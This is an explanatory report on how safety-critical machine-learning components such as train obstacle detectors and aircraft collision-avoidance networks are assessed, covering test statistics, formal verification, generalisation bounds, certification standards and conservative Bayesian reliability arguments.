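Whether the first premise holds depends on the application. Airliners should be safe enough that no catastrophic failure is expected in the whole service life of all aircraft of one type. A modern type makes 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes, so the limit is about 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. US cars have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, or one in roughly 3 million hours at 30 miles per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may want driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that 320 deaths a year from driverless cars would be a disaster in Germany, where about 3,200 people die on the roads each year. A car 1,000 times safer than today's would have one fatal accident in roughly 3 billion hours, which is a lower rate than the limit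 for airliners.

The safe.trAIn target of one miss in 100 obstacles is far less strict. Testers can support it with 299 encounters, so the argument does not rule out black-box testing for that target. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that tests and operating experience, with a modest amount of analysis, can be enough for modest targets. For a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the premise about testing is simple arithmetic, and nobody has found a way to avoid it.

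Understanding the design may not be the only way to fill the gap left by testing. Aviation authorities certify airliners largely by analysing the design, and the safety record suggests that this works. But aviation also requires that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, investigators examine every incident, and authorities can ground a fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. The record does not show how much each of these protections contributes. Understanding every component is not enough to rule out accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby list Ariane 5, Air France flight 447 and the 737 MAX among accidents in which components that met their requirements interacted in ways nobody had foreseen.

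Railways also license train drivers based on training, examinations and experience, without analysing their brains. An assessor can therefore accept a component that nobody fully understands, but this precedent only covers reliability up to the level that human drivers reach.

The fourth premise is the one that researchers in machine learning dispute most. It helps to look at the three things that engineers verify in conventional software, according to Bloomfield and Rushby:

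- The specification fulfils the safety requirements. For an obstacle detector, nobody can write a specification that defines a person in terms of pixels. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call the difference between what a system should do and what its specification covers a semantic gap.
- The program does what the specification says. Engineers can show this for the software that runs the network, because it only multiplies and adds.
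- Anything in the program that goes beyond the requirements is harmless. Training can give a network habits that nobody asked for, and nobody can list them.

Researchers have begun to link groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby think this is still some way from the understanding a safety case needs. Another reply is that nobody has to understand the weights if a program can prove how the network responds to every input in a stated region.

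### Proving what a network does

Formally verifying a network means proving such a statement mathematically. The usual technique, bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest values each neuron can take, layer by layer.

Take a tiny network whose inputs are the brightness of two pixels, x₁ and x₂. Its two hidden neurons compute

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂),

and it reports an obstacle if h₂ − h₁ is greater than 0.1. In a test image both pixels have a brightness of 0.5, so the score is 0.5 and the network reports the obstacle. An engineer wants to prove that it still does so if each pixel changes by up to 0.1:

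- The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0.4 and 0.6.
- Therefore h₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and h₂ between 0.8 and 1.2.
- The score h₂ − h₁ lies between 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 and 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.

Since 0 is below the threshold of 0.1, the proof fails, but the network is robust. The calculation combined the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, and no pair of pixel values produces both. If the program keeps the formulas as well as the limits, it can simplify the score to (x₁ + x₂) − (2x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂ − x₁. This lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the proof succeeds.

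The formula is this simple only because both sums stay positive. If a sum can be positive or negative within the region, the neuron is on for some inputs and off for others. The program can then enclose the neuron's output between two straight lines, which makes the limits looser, or examine the two cases separately. With 20 such neurons there are up to about a million combinations of cases, and with 300 up to about 10⁹⁰. Practical tools therefore start with the straight-line limits and split cases only where those limits are too loose.

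The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its original rules fill a very large table, and researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network has 300 hidden neurons, takes five inputs (the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and both aircraft's speeds) and chooses among five instructions. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that one of these networks always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The proof covers every combination of values in the stated region, which no finite number of tests can do. Their program also found inputs for which some of the networks violated other requirements.

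The case suits formal verification because the inputs are physical quantities. "Near and approaching from the left" translates into ranges for distance and angle, and the table already defines the right answers. Collins Aerospace chose a similar function for an early approval project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes the function as a compact network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing.

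Verification tools have since handled much larger networks. The 2022 round of their annual competition included an image classifier with 138 million weights. The tasks for this network covered input changes ranging from a single altered pixel to slight changes in all 150,528 input values. A small region in a large network can be easier to verify than a large region in a small one, so the number of weights is a poor measure of how useful a proof is. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2025 that robustness guarantees existed only for relatively simple systems and not, for example, for a self-driving car's object detector.

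### Why robustness is not correct perception

For images, the property usually proved is local robustness, which means that the network's answer does not change when every pixel of a given image changes by at most a small amount. This protects against disturbances that are too small for people to see but can completely change a network's answer. It does not show that the answer is right. If the network misses a person in the original image, a proof may only confirm that it misses the same person in all similar images.

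The regions are also small compared with ordinary changes in a scene. Suppose a proof covers changes of up to 2 grey levels out of 255 in each pixel. If a person in a dark coat moves one pixel sideways in front of a pale wall, the pixels along the edge of the coat may change by 100 levels. The new image is outside the region, although a human would hardly notice the difference.

A thousand such proofs cover only a thousand small regions. To estimate how often the network is both right and robust in service, testers have to draw encounters at random and check each one. The proofs make each test stricter, but showing that the failure rate is below 1 per cent still takes 299 encounters.

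Correct answers for single images would still not be enough, because a proof about a single image does not cover the software that combines images and sensors over time. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Its radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. The lidar classification then changed repeatedly between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown". According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car therefore never established her path, although its sensors had detected her in some form for several seconds.

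Proofs are more useful for the decisions that follow perception. Rueß and Burton describe an emergency brake as safe if

EB(S) ⊆ S,

where S is a set of safe states. From any state in S, emergency braking must lead only to other states in S. Engineers can prove this for a model of the vehicle's motion, but S also depends on where the other road users are. If perception misses a cyclist, the proof is about a different situation from the one on the road.

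### Guarantees from the training data

Another kind of mathematical evidence is a generalisation bound. This is an upper limit on a network's error rate on new data, calculated from its results on the data used to train it. The simplest bound extends the correction for testing several versions on the same data. If developers choose among k fixed versions, a failure-free test needs about ln(k/α)/p cases to support an error probability of at most p. Training also amounts to a choice, namely among all networks that the weights could describe. A network with W weights of b bits each has 2^(W × b) possible settings. If it makes no errors on n independent training images, its error probability on new images is at most

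p ≤ (W × b × ln 2 + ln(1/α)) / n

with confidence 1 − α. For a single network that the developers fixed before the test, the first term disappears and the rule of three remains. The table assumes 8 bits per weight and 95 per cent confidence.

| Source of the evidence | Images without error for a limit of 1% | Images without error for a limit of 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test of a finished network | 300 | 30,000 |
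| Training data, 13,000 weights (one ACAS Xu network) | 7.2 million | 720 million |
| Training data, 1 million weights | 555 million | 55 billion |
| Training data, 138 million weights | 77 billion | 7.7 trillion |

With a million training images, the limit for a network with a million weights is 5.5, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. For a network with 13,000 weights, the limit is 7 per cent, which is seven times the safe.trAIn target and 700 times a target of 10⁻⁴.

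These figures are so high because the formula treats every possible setting of the weights as equally likely to result from training. Better bounds take into account how far training moves the weights from a starting point chosen in advance. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach to obtain an error limit of about 16 per cent for networks that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. The networks got about 3 per cent of the test images wrong, so the limit was about five times the measured error. This was still progress, because most earlier bounds for such networks were above 100 per cent.

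All these bounds also assume that the training images are an independent random sample of the images the component will process in operation. Developers usually break this assumption deliberately by adding difficult cases and altered copies of existing images. A developer who has an independent sample can set part of it aside for a test and get a much lower limit on the failure rate from far fewer images. For a failure-rate claim, a generalisation bound therefore adds almost nothing to a good test.

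The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) nevertheless includes quantifiable generalisation bounds among its objectives for learned components. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that applicants typically combine extensive tests on varied data with theoretical analyses. To make such objectives workable, EASA commissioned a two-year research project from Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. Unless the theory improves greatly, the useful number will probably come from the tests.

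### Controlled development

Most of the design evidence that authorities ask for concerns how the developers worked. EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for planned steps that find and correct errors in the learning process. Developers first specify what the data must contain, such as which weather, distances and types of obstacle. They check that the data is complete and the labels are correct, and keep the training, validation and test images apart. They record how they produced each version of the network, so that engineers can trace a later error to a dataset or a training run. Finally, they show that the network behaves the same on the vehicle's computer as on the one where they trained it.

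These controls can find test images that slipped into the training data, a missing weather condition, or a mistake in transferring the weights. Large datasets make them harder to apply. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that training needs so much data that another AI system often supplies the labels, which they do not consider high quality.

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel applied a controlled process to a network that finds airport signs in images from a taxiing aircraft. The network has to work in normal light and clear visibility, recognise signs between 10 and 30 pixels high, process an image within 100 milliseconds and detect more than 95 per cent of signs. They chose these figures arbitrarily, as an illustration. They generated about 1,000 images with a flight simulator, selected 500 and set aside 30 per cent of those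 for testing. They also took about 50 frames from published cockpit videos.

The paper shows how this work can meet the objectives for Level D of DO-178C, but the test results have little statistical value. The researchers enlarged the simulated dataset from 100 to 500 images until the network reached the desired result on the test images, so the test results influenced the development. They used the real frames for testing and later for further training. Even if the network had found the sign in all 50 frames, that would not quite have supported a detection rate of 95 per cent, which takes 59 independent signs without a miss.

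The same network can also fall under different levels, depending on how much harm an error could do. If it reads signs aloud to a pilot, who can still see them, Level D is sufficient. If it brakes the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, the system needs Level C, and if it guides an aircraft without a pilot, the system needs Level B or A. The level determines how much evidence the developers must produce, but the network makes the same errors in all three uses.

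### What the standards require

No standard for railways, cars or aircraft yet describes a complete process for approving a learned component whose failure could kill people. The table shows the position in October 2026.

| Document | Status | Evidence from development | Statistical performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Issue 2 from March 2024, Issue 3 proposed in June 2026 | Data management, training records, explainability, robustness | Results on independent data and a generalisation bound |
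| ED-324/ARP6983 (aviation) | Draft | Requirements, data, model design, verification | Required level of performance for each component |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (road vehicles) | Published in December 2024 | Safety argument with evidence from the whole life cycle | Applicant selects measures and limits |
| IEC 61508 (general) | In force, no rules for developing learned components | Measures for each SIL | Failure-rate band for each safety function |
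| EN 50716 (railway software) | Published in 2023, AI only in an annex | Measures for each SIL | None for the software itself |

Aviation has the most detailed plans. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) says authorities should ask applicants how developers selected and labelled the data, whether the tests cover abnormal and extreme conditions, and how the operator will notice if performance declines. EASA's proposal for a third issue of its concept paper adds techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

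These papers are guidance, and binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the individual areas of aviation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA currently accepts only components that developers train on labelled data before use, and none at Levels A or B.

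ED-324/ARP6983 is a joint standard of the European body EUROCAE and its US counterpart SAE International, meant to apply on both sides of the Atlantic. In August 2025, the two bodies aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025). The target is now 31 December 2026, according to *WG-114*, the web page of the EUROCAE working group responsible for the standard. The first edition will cover only Levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

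Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA is concerned that the draft emphasizes the development process rather than the finished model. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for the model itself and show that it meets them. These include its expected error on new inputs, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes, and how completely the data covers the permitted inputs. An applicant with excellent development records would still have to measure how often the network is wrong.

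For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 describes a life cycle that runs from the choice of method through data and safety analysis to verification. Zeller and Schnitzer note that it does not state which safety requirements an AI system must meet. In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) explain how measurements in service can support the safety argument. For example, a manufacturer could set a limit on how often a detector misses the same person in five successive images. If the detector exceeds the limit, engineers have to find the cause and correct the system or its safety argument.

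Outside these industries, developers can turn to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. Locherer and colleagues count it among the first standards that require a safety argument. But an ISO/IEC technical report can only give information and advice, so it does not supply the rules missing from IEC 61508. EN 50716 describes the challenges of AI only in general terms.

From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning. Locherer and colleagues find that these bodies do not yet have concrete methods they all accept for assessing such components, though they do for conventional software.

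### The safety argument for a driverless regional train

The safe.trAIn project had to build its safety argument without such rules. Its researchers started from a list of 22 known weaknesses of AI systems, which they call AI safety concerns. The applicant must show that each relevant concern is under control. Zeller and Schnitzer report the evidence the project found for its obstacle detector.

| Evidence | Safety concerns |
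|---|---|
| Reviews, documentation and defined procedures | Definition of the ODD, performance requirements, development records, transparency, data sources, understanding of the data, choice of model |
| Measurements on the data | Bias, wrong labels, insufficient coverage, faulty division into training and test data |
| Analysis and tests of the network | Overfitting and underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness |
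| Tests of the integrated system | Hardware, integration, data in operation |
| Mitigation not demonstrated | Synthetic data, rare cases, uncertainty, data drift |
| Not relevant to this train | Change in what counts as an obstacle |

Zeller and Schnitzer name suitable methods for 17 of the 21 relevant concerns. The project could not show that it had mitigated the other four. It could not show that synthetic images are close enough to real ones. It had no method for finding the rare cases within the ODD and no reliable way to recognise inputs unlike the training data. It did not work on measuring the network's uncertainty. Methods exist for detecting data drift, a gradual change in the inputs during operation, but the project had not applied them to the train.

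These four concerns are important despite being few, because they all affect how the network behaves on inputs its developers did not have. They also weaken evidence for the other concerns. For example, *Landscape of AI safety concerns* tests the robustness of a network that finds the track by altering the brightness and contrast of real images. The altered images are synthetic, so the result is only as good as the evidence that they resemble real ones.

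The researchers turn each concern into requirements that an assessor can mark as met or not met. To address wrong labels, people must have checked more than a set percentage of all labels. The developers must also train a second network on deliberately wrong labels and show that its performance differs from that of the first by no more than a set amount. For robustness, the track detector must reach a minimum score under each listed condition, such as poor light or dust on the lens. The researchers leave out deliberate attacks on the images because they judged these very unlikely in their risk analysis.

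Experts have to choose all these limits, and the researchers acknowledge that it may be unclear how a limit for one component affects the safety of the train. Their score for the track detector, for example, divides the number of pixels that both the network and the label mark as track by the number that at least one of them marks. Suppose the experts require an average score of 0.95. A network that scores 0.97 on 98 per cent of the images and zero on the rest would pass with an average of 0.951, although it fails to find any track in one image out of 50.

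The researchers do not claim that their measurements are enough to rule out the concerns. No one can show that the list of concerns is complete, and the researchers recommend extending it whenever a new one appears. Competing methods have the same difficulty. Zeller and Schnitzer cite a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake with a very restricted ODD, and find the argument huge but possibly still incomplete.

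### Whether good development implies a failure rate

A SIL combines a failure-rate band with development measures, but the measures don't by themselves prove the rate. Bloomfield and Rushby also connect the two when they tentatively associate Level D with failure rates of about 10⁻³. This connection is reasonable for conventional software because careful work can remove faults, and software with no faults doesn't fail.

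The runway-sign network shows why this does not carry over. It can meet every Level D objective while missing almost one sign in 20, or about one per departure if the aircraft passes 20 signs on its way to the runway. This is acceptable because the pilot can also see the signs. The process itself does not make the network reliable. Two teams could follow it and keep equally good records, yet produce networks that miss 1 per cent and 5 per cent of signs, and they could only discover the difference by testing.

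Process evidence makes that test more credible. It can show that the developers kept the test images separate, that the labels are right, and that the train runs the version they tested. Without it, an assessor has little reason to accept 299 successful encounters as 299 independent results.

In principle, a development process's track record could support a claim about the failure rate of the components it produces. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of the components developed under a standard meet their target failure rate, an assessor would need 59 comparable components from different projects, all of which had met their target. Somebody would have to measure each component's failure rate in tests or in service. No such record exists for ED-324, which is still a draft.

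## Combining design evidence with test results

A good development record does not prove a failure rate, but it can give an assessor some confidence before the test starts. Bayes' rule combines this confidence with the test results. Suppose an assessor considers only two possibilities for an obstacle detector, that it misses one obstacle in 1,000 or one in 50. From the design evidence, the assessor gives the better case a probability of 80 per cent. The detector then passes 100 encounters. A good detector does this with a probability of 90 per cent and a poor one with 13 per cent, so the probability that the detector is good rises to

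0.8 × 0.90 / (0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.13) = 96 per cent.

In reality the failure probability X can have any value between 0 and 1. The assessor therefore needs a prior distribution f(x), which describes how likely each value is before the test. After n tests without a failure, the probability that X is at most p is

P(X ≤ p | n passes) = ∫₀ᵖ (1 − x)ⁿ f(x) dx / ∫₀¹ (1 − x)ⁿ f(x) dx.

This is a probability that the component meets its limit, unlike a classical confidence level. Zhao, Robu and colleagues stress in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2020) that the two have radically different meanings, although people base decisions on either.

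### The price of a convenient prior

Design evidence rarely justifies a complete distribution, so analysts often choose one that is easy to calculate with. Suppose developers persuade an assessor that detectors like theirs miss one obstacle in 1,000 on average, and the assessor chooses an exponential distribution of miss rates with this mean. Before the first test, that prior gives a 99.995 per cent probability that the detector misses at most one obstacle in 100. Almost one in ten such detectors could miss slightly more than one obstacle in 100 while the others miss none, so the average alone justifies only 90 per cent confidence, and the additional confidence comes entirely from the choice of distribution.

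A uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, looks more neutral. With it, software that handles 4,602 demands in a row has a 99 per cent chance of handling the next 46. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to values below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. They then found the prior that matches these probabilities and gives the lowest chance of handling the next 46 demands. Under that prior, a 99 per cent chance requires 46,861 demands without a failure.

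The uniform prior puts most of its weight on failure probabilities so high that a short test rules them out. The least favourable prior puts 99.99 per cent of its weight on a single value of about one in 4,200, which takes far longer to rule out. The factor of ten is specific to this example, in which the assessor starts with almost no confidence that the software is reliable, but it shows how much a prior can assume beyond what the assessor believes.

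### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give. Their example uses the RAND report's benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The claim is that a driverless car's death rate is no higher, so p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.

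1. The assessor names an engineering goal ε that is stricter than the claim, and a probability θ that the car meets it. Here the goal is 100 times stricter than the claim, and θ is 0.9. The assessor could base θ on simulations or on the verification of a simple safety subsystem.
2. The assessor also names a floor that no car can beat. Zhao and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, because a tyre or an engine can always fail on a motorway.
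3. Infinitely many priors agree with these statements. Each gives the same result as some prior with only three possible values: one that meets the goal, one between the goal and the claim, and one that violates the claim. Moving the weight of the middle value to the third always lowers the final confidence, so the least favourable prior has only two values.
4. If the test shows no deaths, the least favourable position for the first value is exactly at ε, because a car that only just meets its goal is the least likely to pass. The least favourable position for the second is just above p, because a car that only just violates the claim is the most likely to pass.

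Bayes' rule with these two values gives

P(X ≤ p | n miles without a death) ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Setting the right-hand side equal to the required confidence c and solving for the distance gives

n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε).

For c = 0.95 and θ = 0.9, the logarithm is 0.75 and the distance is 69 million miles, a quarter of the classical 275 million. Zhao and colleagues also calculated that a weak belief of θ = 0.1 requires 476 million miles. The other conservative figures in the table follow from the same formula.

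| Belief that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death for 95% | Miles without a death for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 629 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 426 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 222 million |
| 95% | 0 | 153 million |
| Classical test | 275 million | 422 million |

The conservative method needs as many miles as the classical test when the assessor's prior belief, θ, is about 50 per cent, and none when θ is 95 per cent, because the assessor then has the required confidence before the car has driven. The reduction in miles therefore comes from the prior, and a safety case that relies on it must justify θ as carefully as the test results.

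The goal must also be much stricter than the claim. Suppose the claim is that an obstacle detector misses at most one obstacle in 100, and the assessor is 90 per cent sure that it meets a goal of at most one in 1,000. The conservative method then needs 83 encounters without a miss instead of 299. If the goal is nine in 1,000 and the assessor is equally sure that the detector meets it, the number rises to about 740. Testing can never support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor's stated beliefs are consistent with a detector that only just meets the goal.

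### What one failure does

If the car drives 69 million miles without a death and then kills someone, it must reach a total of about 1.56 billion miles with no second death to regain 95 per cent confidence, according to the theorem of Zhao and colleagues. A classical test designed to allow one death would require 435 million miles.

The difference arises because a death changes which prior is least favourable. That prior now puts the 90 per cent belief at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, where a death is almost impossible, so the accident is strong evidence that the car violates the claim. The floor had no effect on the failure-free result, but here raising it to 10⁻¹² reduces the total to about 920 million miles. A company that relies on a strong prior should agree on the floor with its assessor before testing begins, when nobody knows whether it will matter.

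Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found another problem in assessing a monitor that permits or blocks a car's proposed actions. The monitor can miss hazards or raise false alarms. Suppose the assessor states a lower bound only for the total probability of these errors, and the monitor then fails once. Further failure-free operation can restore the assessor's confidence if the log records only "one failure", but no amount of it can do so if the log identifies the failure as a missed hazard.

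The stated beliefs allow for a monitor that meets its goal and makes only false alarms. In that case, one missed hazard proves that the monitor does not meet its goal. The less detailed log hides this possibility, which leads to a more optimistic conclusion. The assessor can prevent this total loss of confidence by stating a separate floor for each kind of error, but needs evidence for both. The calculation also assumes that the log labels every decision correctly.

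### Possible perfection

Sometimes design evidence supports a different belief, that the software contains no dangerous faults. Bertolino and Strigini explain why this belief is useful for systems with long service lives. If software fails with probability q > 0 each time it runs, the probability that it completes T runs without failing is (1 − q)ᵀ, which approaches zero as T grows. Fault-free software never fails, so the probability of completing all T runs is at least the probability that the software is fault-free, however long the service life.

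| System and total use | Survival at q = 10⁻³ | Survival at q = 10⁻⁷ | Survival at q = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear shutdown system, 60 demands in 30 years | 94% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| Airliner type, 3.6 million flights | About 0 | 70% | 99.6% |
| Car model, 3 billion trips | About 0 | About 0 | 5% |

If the car model has a 90 per cent probability of being perfect, meaning that it will never fail, it has at least a 90 per cent chance of completing its 3 billion trips without a failure. Even with a failure probability of one in a billion per trip, that chance would be only 5 per cent.

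Failure-free operation raises the probability of perfection from its initial value P₀ to

P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)ⁿ],

where q is the failure probability if the software is faulty. Suppose P₀ is 50 per cent. If any fault would show up once in 100 demands, 299 passed tests raise the probability to 95 per cent. If the fault would show up only once in a million demands, the probability stays at 50.01 per cent. Tests are therefore good at ruling out gross faults. Bertolino and Strigini mention the Space Shuttle software, whose first delivered version had a fault that appeared in more than one in 100 start-ups.

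They consider a 90 per cent probability of perfection plausible for a very simple program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, if engineers have checked it thoroughly. A 90 per cent probability that a program is free of one class of fault can also be plausible if a formal proof excludes that class. The best evidence would be statistics on how many similar programs turned out to be fault-free, but Bertolino and Strigini found that nobody was collecting them.

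Such a belief is not reasonable for a vision network. In a comparison that Salako and Muhammad (2026) cite, 16 leading pedestrian detectors made errors across six datasets. But an assessor can reasonably believe that the program running the network never deadlocks or always answers within 100 milliseconds, or that a small checker has no dangerous faults.

The last belief can reduce the failure probability of the whole system. Suppose the network misses one obstacle in 100, and an independent checker that also looks for obstacles has a 90 per cent probability of perfection. Both then miss the same obstacle with a probability of at most

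0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

The calculation doesn't require the two to fail independently, because it assumes that a faulty checker fails whenever the network does. However, the figure is an average over the assessor's uncertainty. If the checker has a fault, every train in the fleet has it, and the miss probability may be one in 100 on all of them. To count as perfect, the checker must also detect every dangerous obstacle, which a lidar with wide gaps between its beams cannot do.

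### From local robustness to a failure probability

An assessor who has to put a number on a perception network needs some way to derive it from design evidence. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, calculate a failure probability from the network's robustness, partly to supply the prior for the method of Zhao and colleagues. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often each cell occurs in operation, and measure how often the network is wrong within it. The overall failure probability is then

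P(failure) = sum of P(cell) × P(wrong answer in the cell) over all cells.

The first example is a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points in a square into two classes. The points could stand for red and green signals. The researchers used 62,500 cells, each small enough that all its points should belong to the same class. They then repeated the calculation on two more artificial datasets.

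| Dataset | Error on test data | Estimate from the cells | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.49% | 3.7 |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% | 9.7 |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% | 1.5 |

The estimated failure probability is lower than the measured error in every case. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the robustness of the networks, but they also assume that the data are representative of operation. If so, the error on test data is a direct estimate of the failure probability, and the two figures should agree.

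The gap probably arises from how the method treats cells that contain no data. The right answer in these cells is unknown, so the method accepts the network's most frequent answer as correct. A network that is wrong throughout such a cell therefore gets a perfect score for it. The gap is largest for the sparse data, which leave more cells empty, and smallest for the dense data.

Images have too many possible cells to check them all. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image into a few numbers, use these to estimate how common the image is in operation, and test the network on slightly altered versions of a sample of images. They applied this to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects, including a pipe and its docking cage, and to a real ground vehicle that recognises five traffic signs. In both cases the estimates settled as the sample grew, which shows that the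 sample was large enough. The estimates can still be wrong if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

Training on deliberately disturbed images lowered the estimated failure probability of the underwater vehicle's network. The same training reduced the average precision of the ground vehicle's detector from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

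Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions behind the model, including representative data, the rule for empty cells, and an even spread of inputs within each cell. For images, the model also ignores uncertainty in the operational profile and in the robustness measurements. They acknowledge that it is still hard to learn the profile from sparse data and to find the right answer for an input without a human label.

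Developers can use the model to find where a network is fragile in common situations. If an assessor uses it as a prior for a safety claim, it could be too optimistic by the same factor as in these examples. The assessor must also avoid counting the same images twice, once in the prior and again as test results.

### Which evidence bears on the failure rate

Burton sorts the evidence for a safety case into four categories, illustrated here with the detection of pedestrians from a car.

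| Category | Example | Bearing on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | Share of pedestrians missed in representative tests | Direct |
| Weaknesses of the network | Robustness to small changes, errors in successive images | Indirect |
| Measures during operation | Comparison with another sensor | Direct if testers measure the share of errors caught |
| Measures during design | Balanced training data, choice of network | Indirect, through better results in the other categories |

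Inferring a failure rate from indirect evidence takes what Burton calls a "leap of faith". A balanced training set may make misses rarer, but nobody can calculate by how much. Burton therefore asks researchers to show how strongly each property they measure is related to the failure rate. Until they do, an assessor who uses indirect evidence to choose a prior has to rely on judgment.

Burton also argues that direct measurement is usually not enough by itself, because tests cover only part of a complex environment. Evidence about weaknesses can show which errors to look for and whether later processing can filter them out. For example, a tracker can compensate for one missed image more easily than for five in a row.

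Measures taken during operation can lower the failure rate by a known factor. But as with redundant channels, proving that factor takes about as many encounters as testing the whole system.

### How much testing a prior can replace

A starting belief of 90 per cent, based on design evidence, reduces the testing needed for 95 per cent confidence to about a quarter. For a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, that still leaves about 75 million hours. Reducing the testing by a factor of 100 takes a starting belief of 94.9 per cent, which is almost the 95 per cent that the test is meant to support. The method is more useful for modest targets. Zhao and colleagues give the example of vehicles that inspect offshore rigs. If such a vehicle is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles and the assessor is already 90 per cent sure that it fails at most once in 10,000, about 830 miles of testing are enough instead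 of 3,000.

Zhao and colleagues write that nobody has worked out how to support strong enough priors for autonomous vehicles. Salako and Muhammad (2026) recommend formal interviews with experts, who consider independent test results, robustness analyses, the development record and experience with comparable systems. Analysts used such interviews in a large US study of nuclear risks. The interviews make the judgement traceable and reduce bias, but they can't show that a prior of 90 per cent is right and one of 50 per cent is wrong.

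If experts disagree, the assessor should repeat the calculation with each defensible value. For the obstacle detector with a goal of one miss in 1,000, a belief of 90 per cent requires 83 encounters and a belief of 50 per cent requires 326. A cautious assessor would then require at least the 299 encounters of the classical test, so the design evidence would not reduce the testing. Developers benefit from a high value, so independent experts should choose the value before anyone sees the test results.

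A track record of comparable detectors would be more convincing than an interview, but building one takes a lot of testing. Supporting a belief of 90 per cent takes 29 detectors that all met the goal. Demonstrating one miss in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters for each detector, or 87,000 in total. The resulting prior saves 216 encounters per new detector, so it takes about 400 new detectors to save as many encounters as the record required. No single train manufacturer will develop that many separate designs, but an industry that shares its results might, if it counts successive versions of the same detector as comparable.

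## Proving safety again for each new version or system

Successive versions of a detector can form a track record only if the results for one version are evidence about the next. A component's failure probability is the total frequency of the inputs it gets wrong. Retraining changes which inputs it gets wrong, and a new route changes how often those inputs occur. After either change, the failure probability is different from the one the old tests measured.

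In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Thomas (2020) writes that testers must repeat the tests after any change to the software unless they can show formally that the change cannot affect reliability. In his example, a system is allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 hours, and showing this with 99 per cent confidence takes about 200 days of testing on one unit. If the developers release a version every three months, the next version comes out before that test is finished.

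Thomas's exception helps when engineers move a network to a faster processor and can show that it still computes the same outputs. It doesn't help with retraining, which can change every weight, because nobody can trace which images those changes affect.

### What carries over

| Change | Recordings and labels | Old test results | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Reusable if the developers have not tuned the network on them | Not valid for the new weights | Hazard analysis, ODD, operational profile |
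| New sensor | Mostly unusable | Not valid | Hazard analysis, list of scenarios, test site |
| New route or city | Reusable, with additions for new conditions | Valid for conditions that both places share | All evidence about the component itself |
| New product | Reusable if the sensors and their mounting match | Not valid, but may support a prior | Test methods, tools, parts of the hazard analysis |

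A camera with a different lens or at a different height produces different images of the same scene, so the team can reuse its list of scenarios but has to stage the encounters again. It could instead alter the old recordings to imitate the new camera, but someone would then have to show that the synthetic images are accurate enough.

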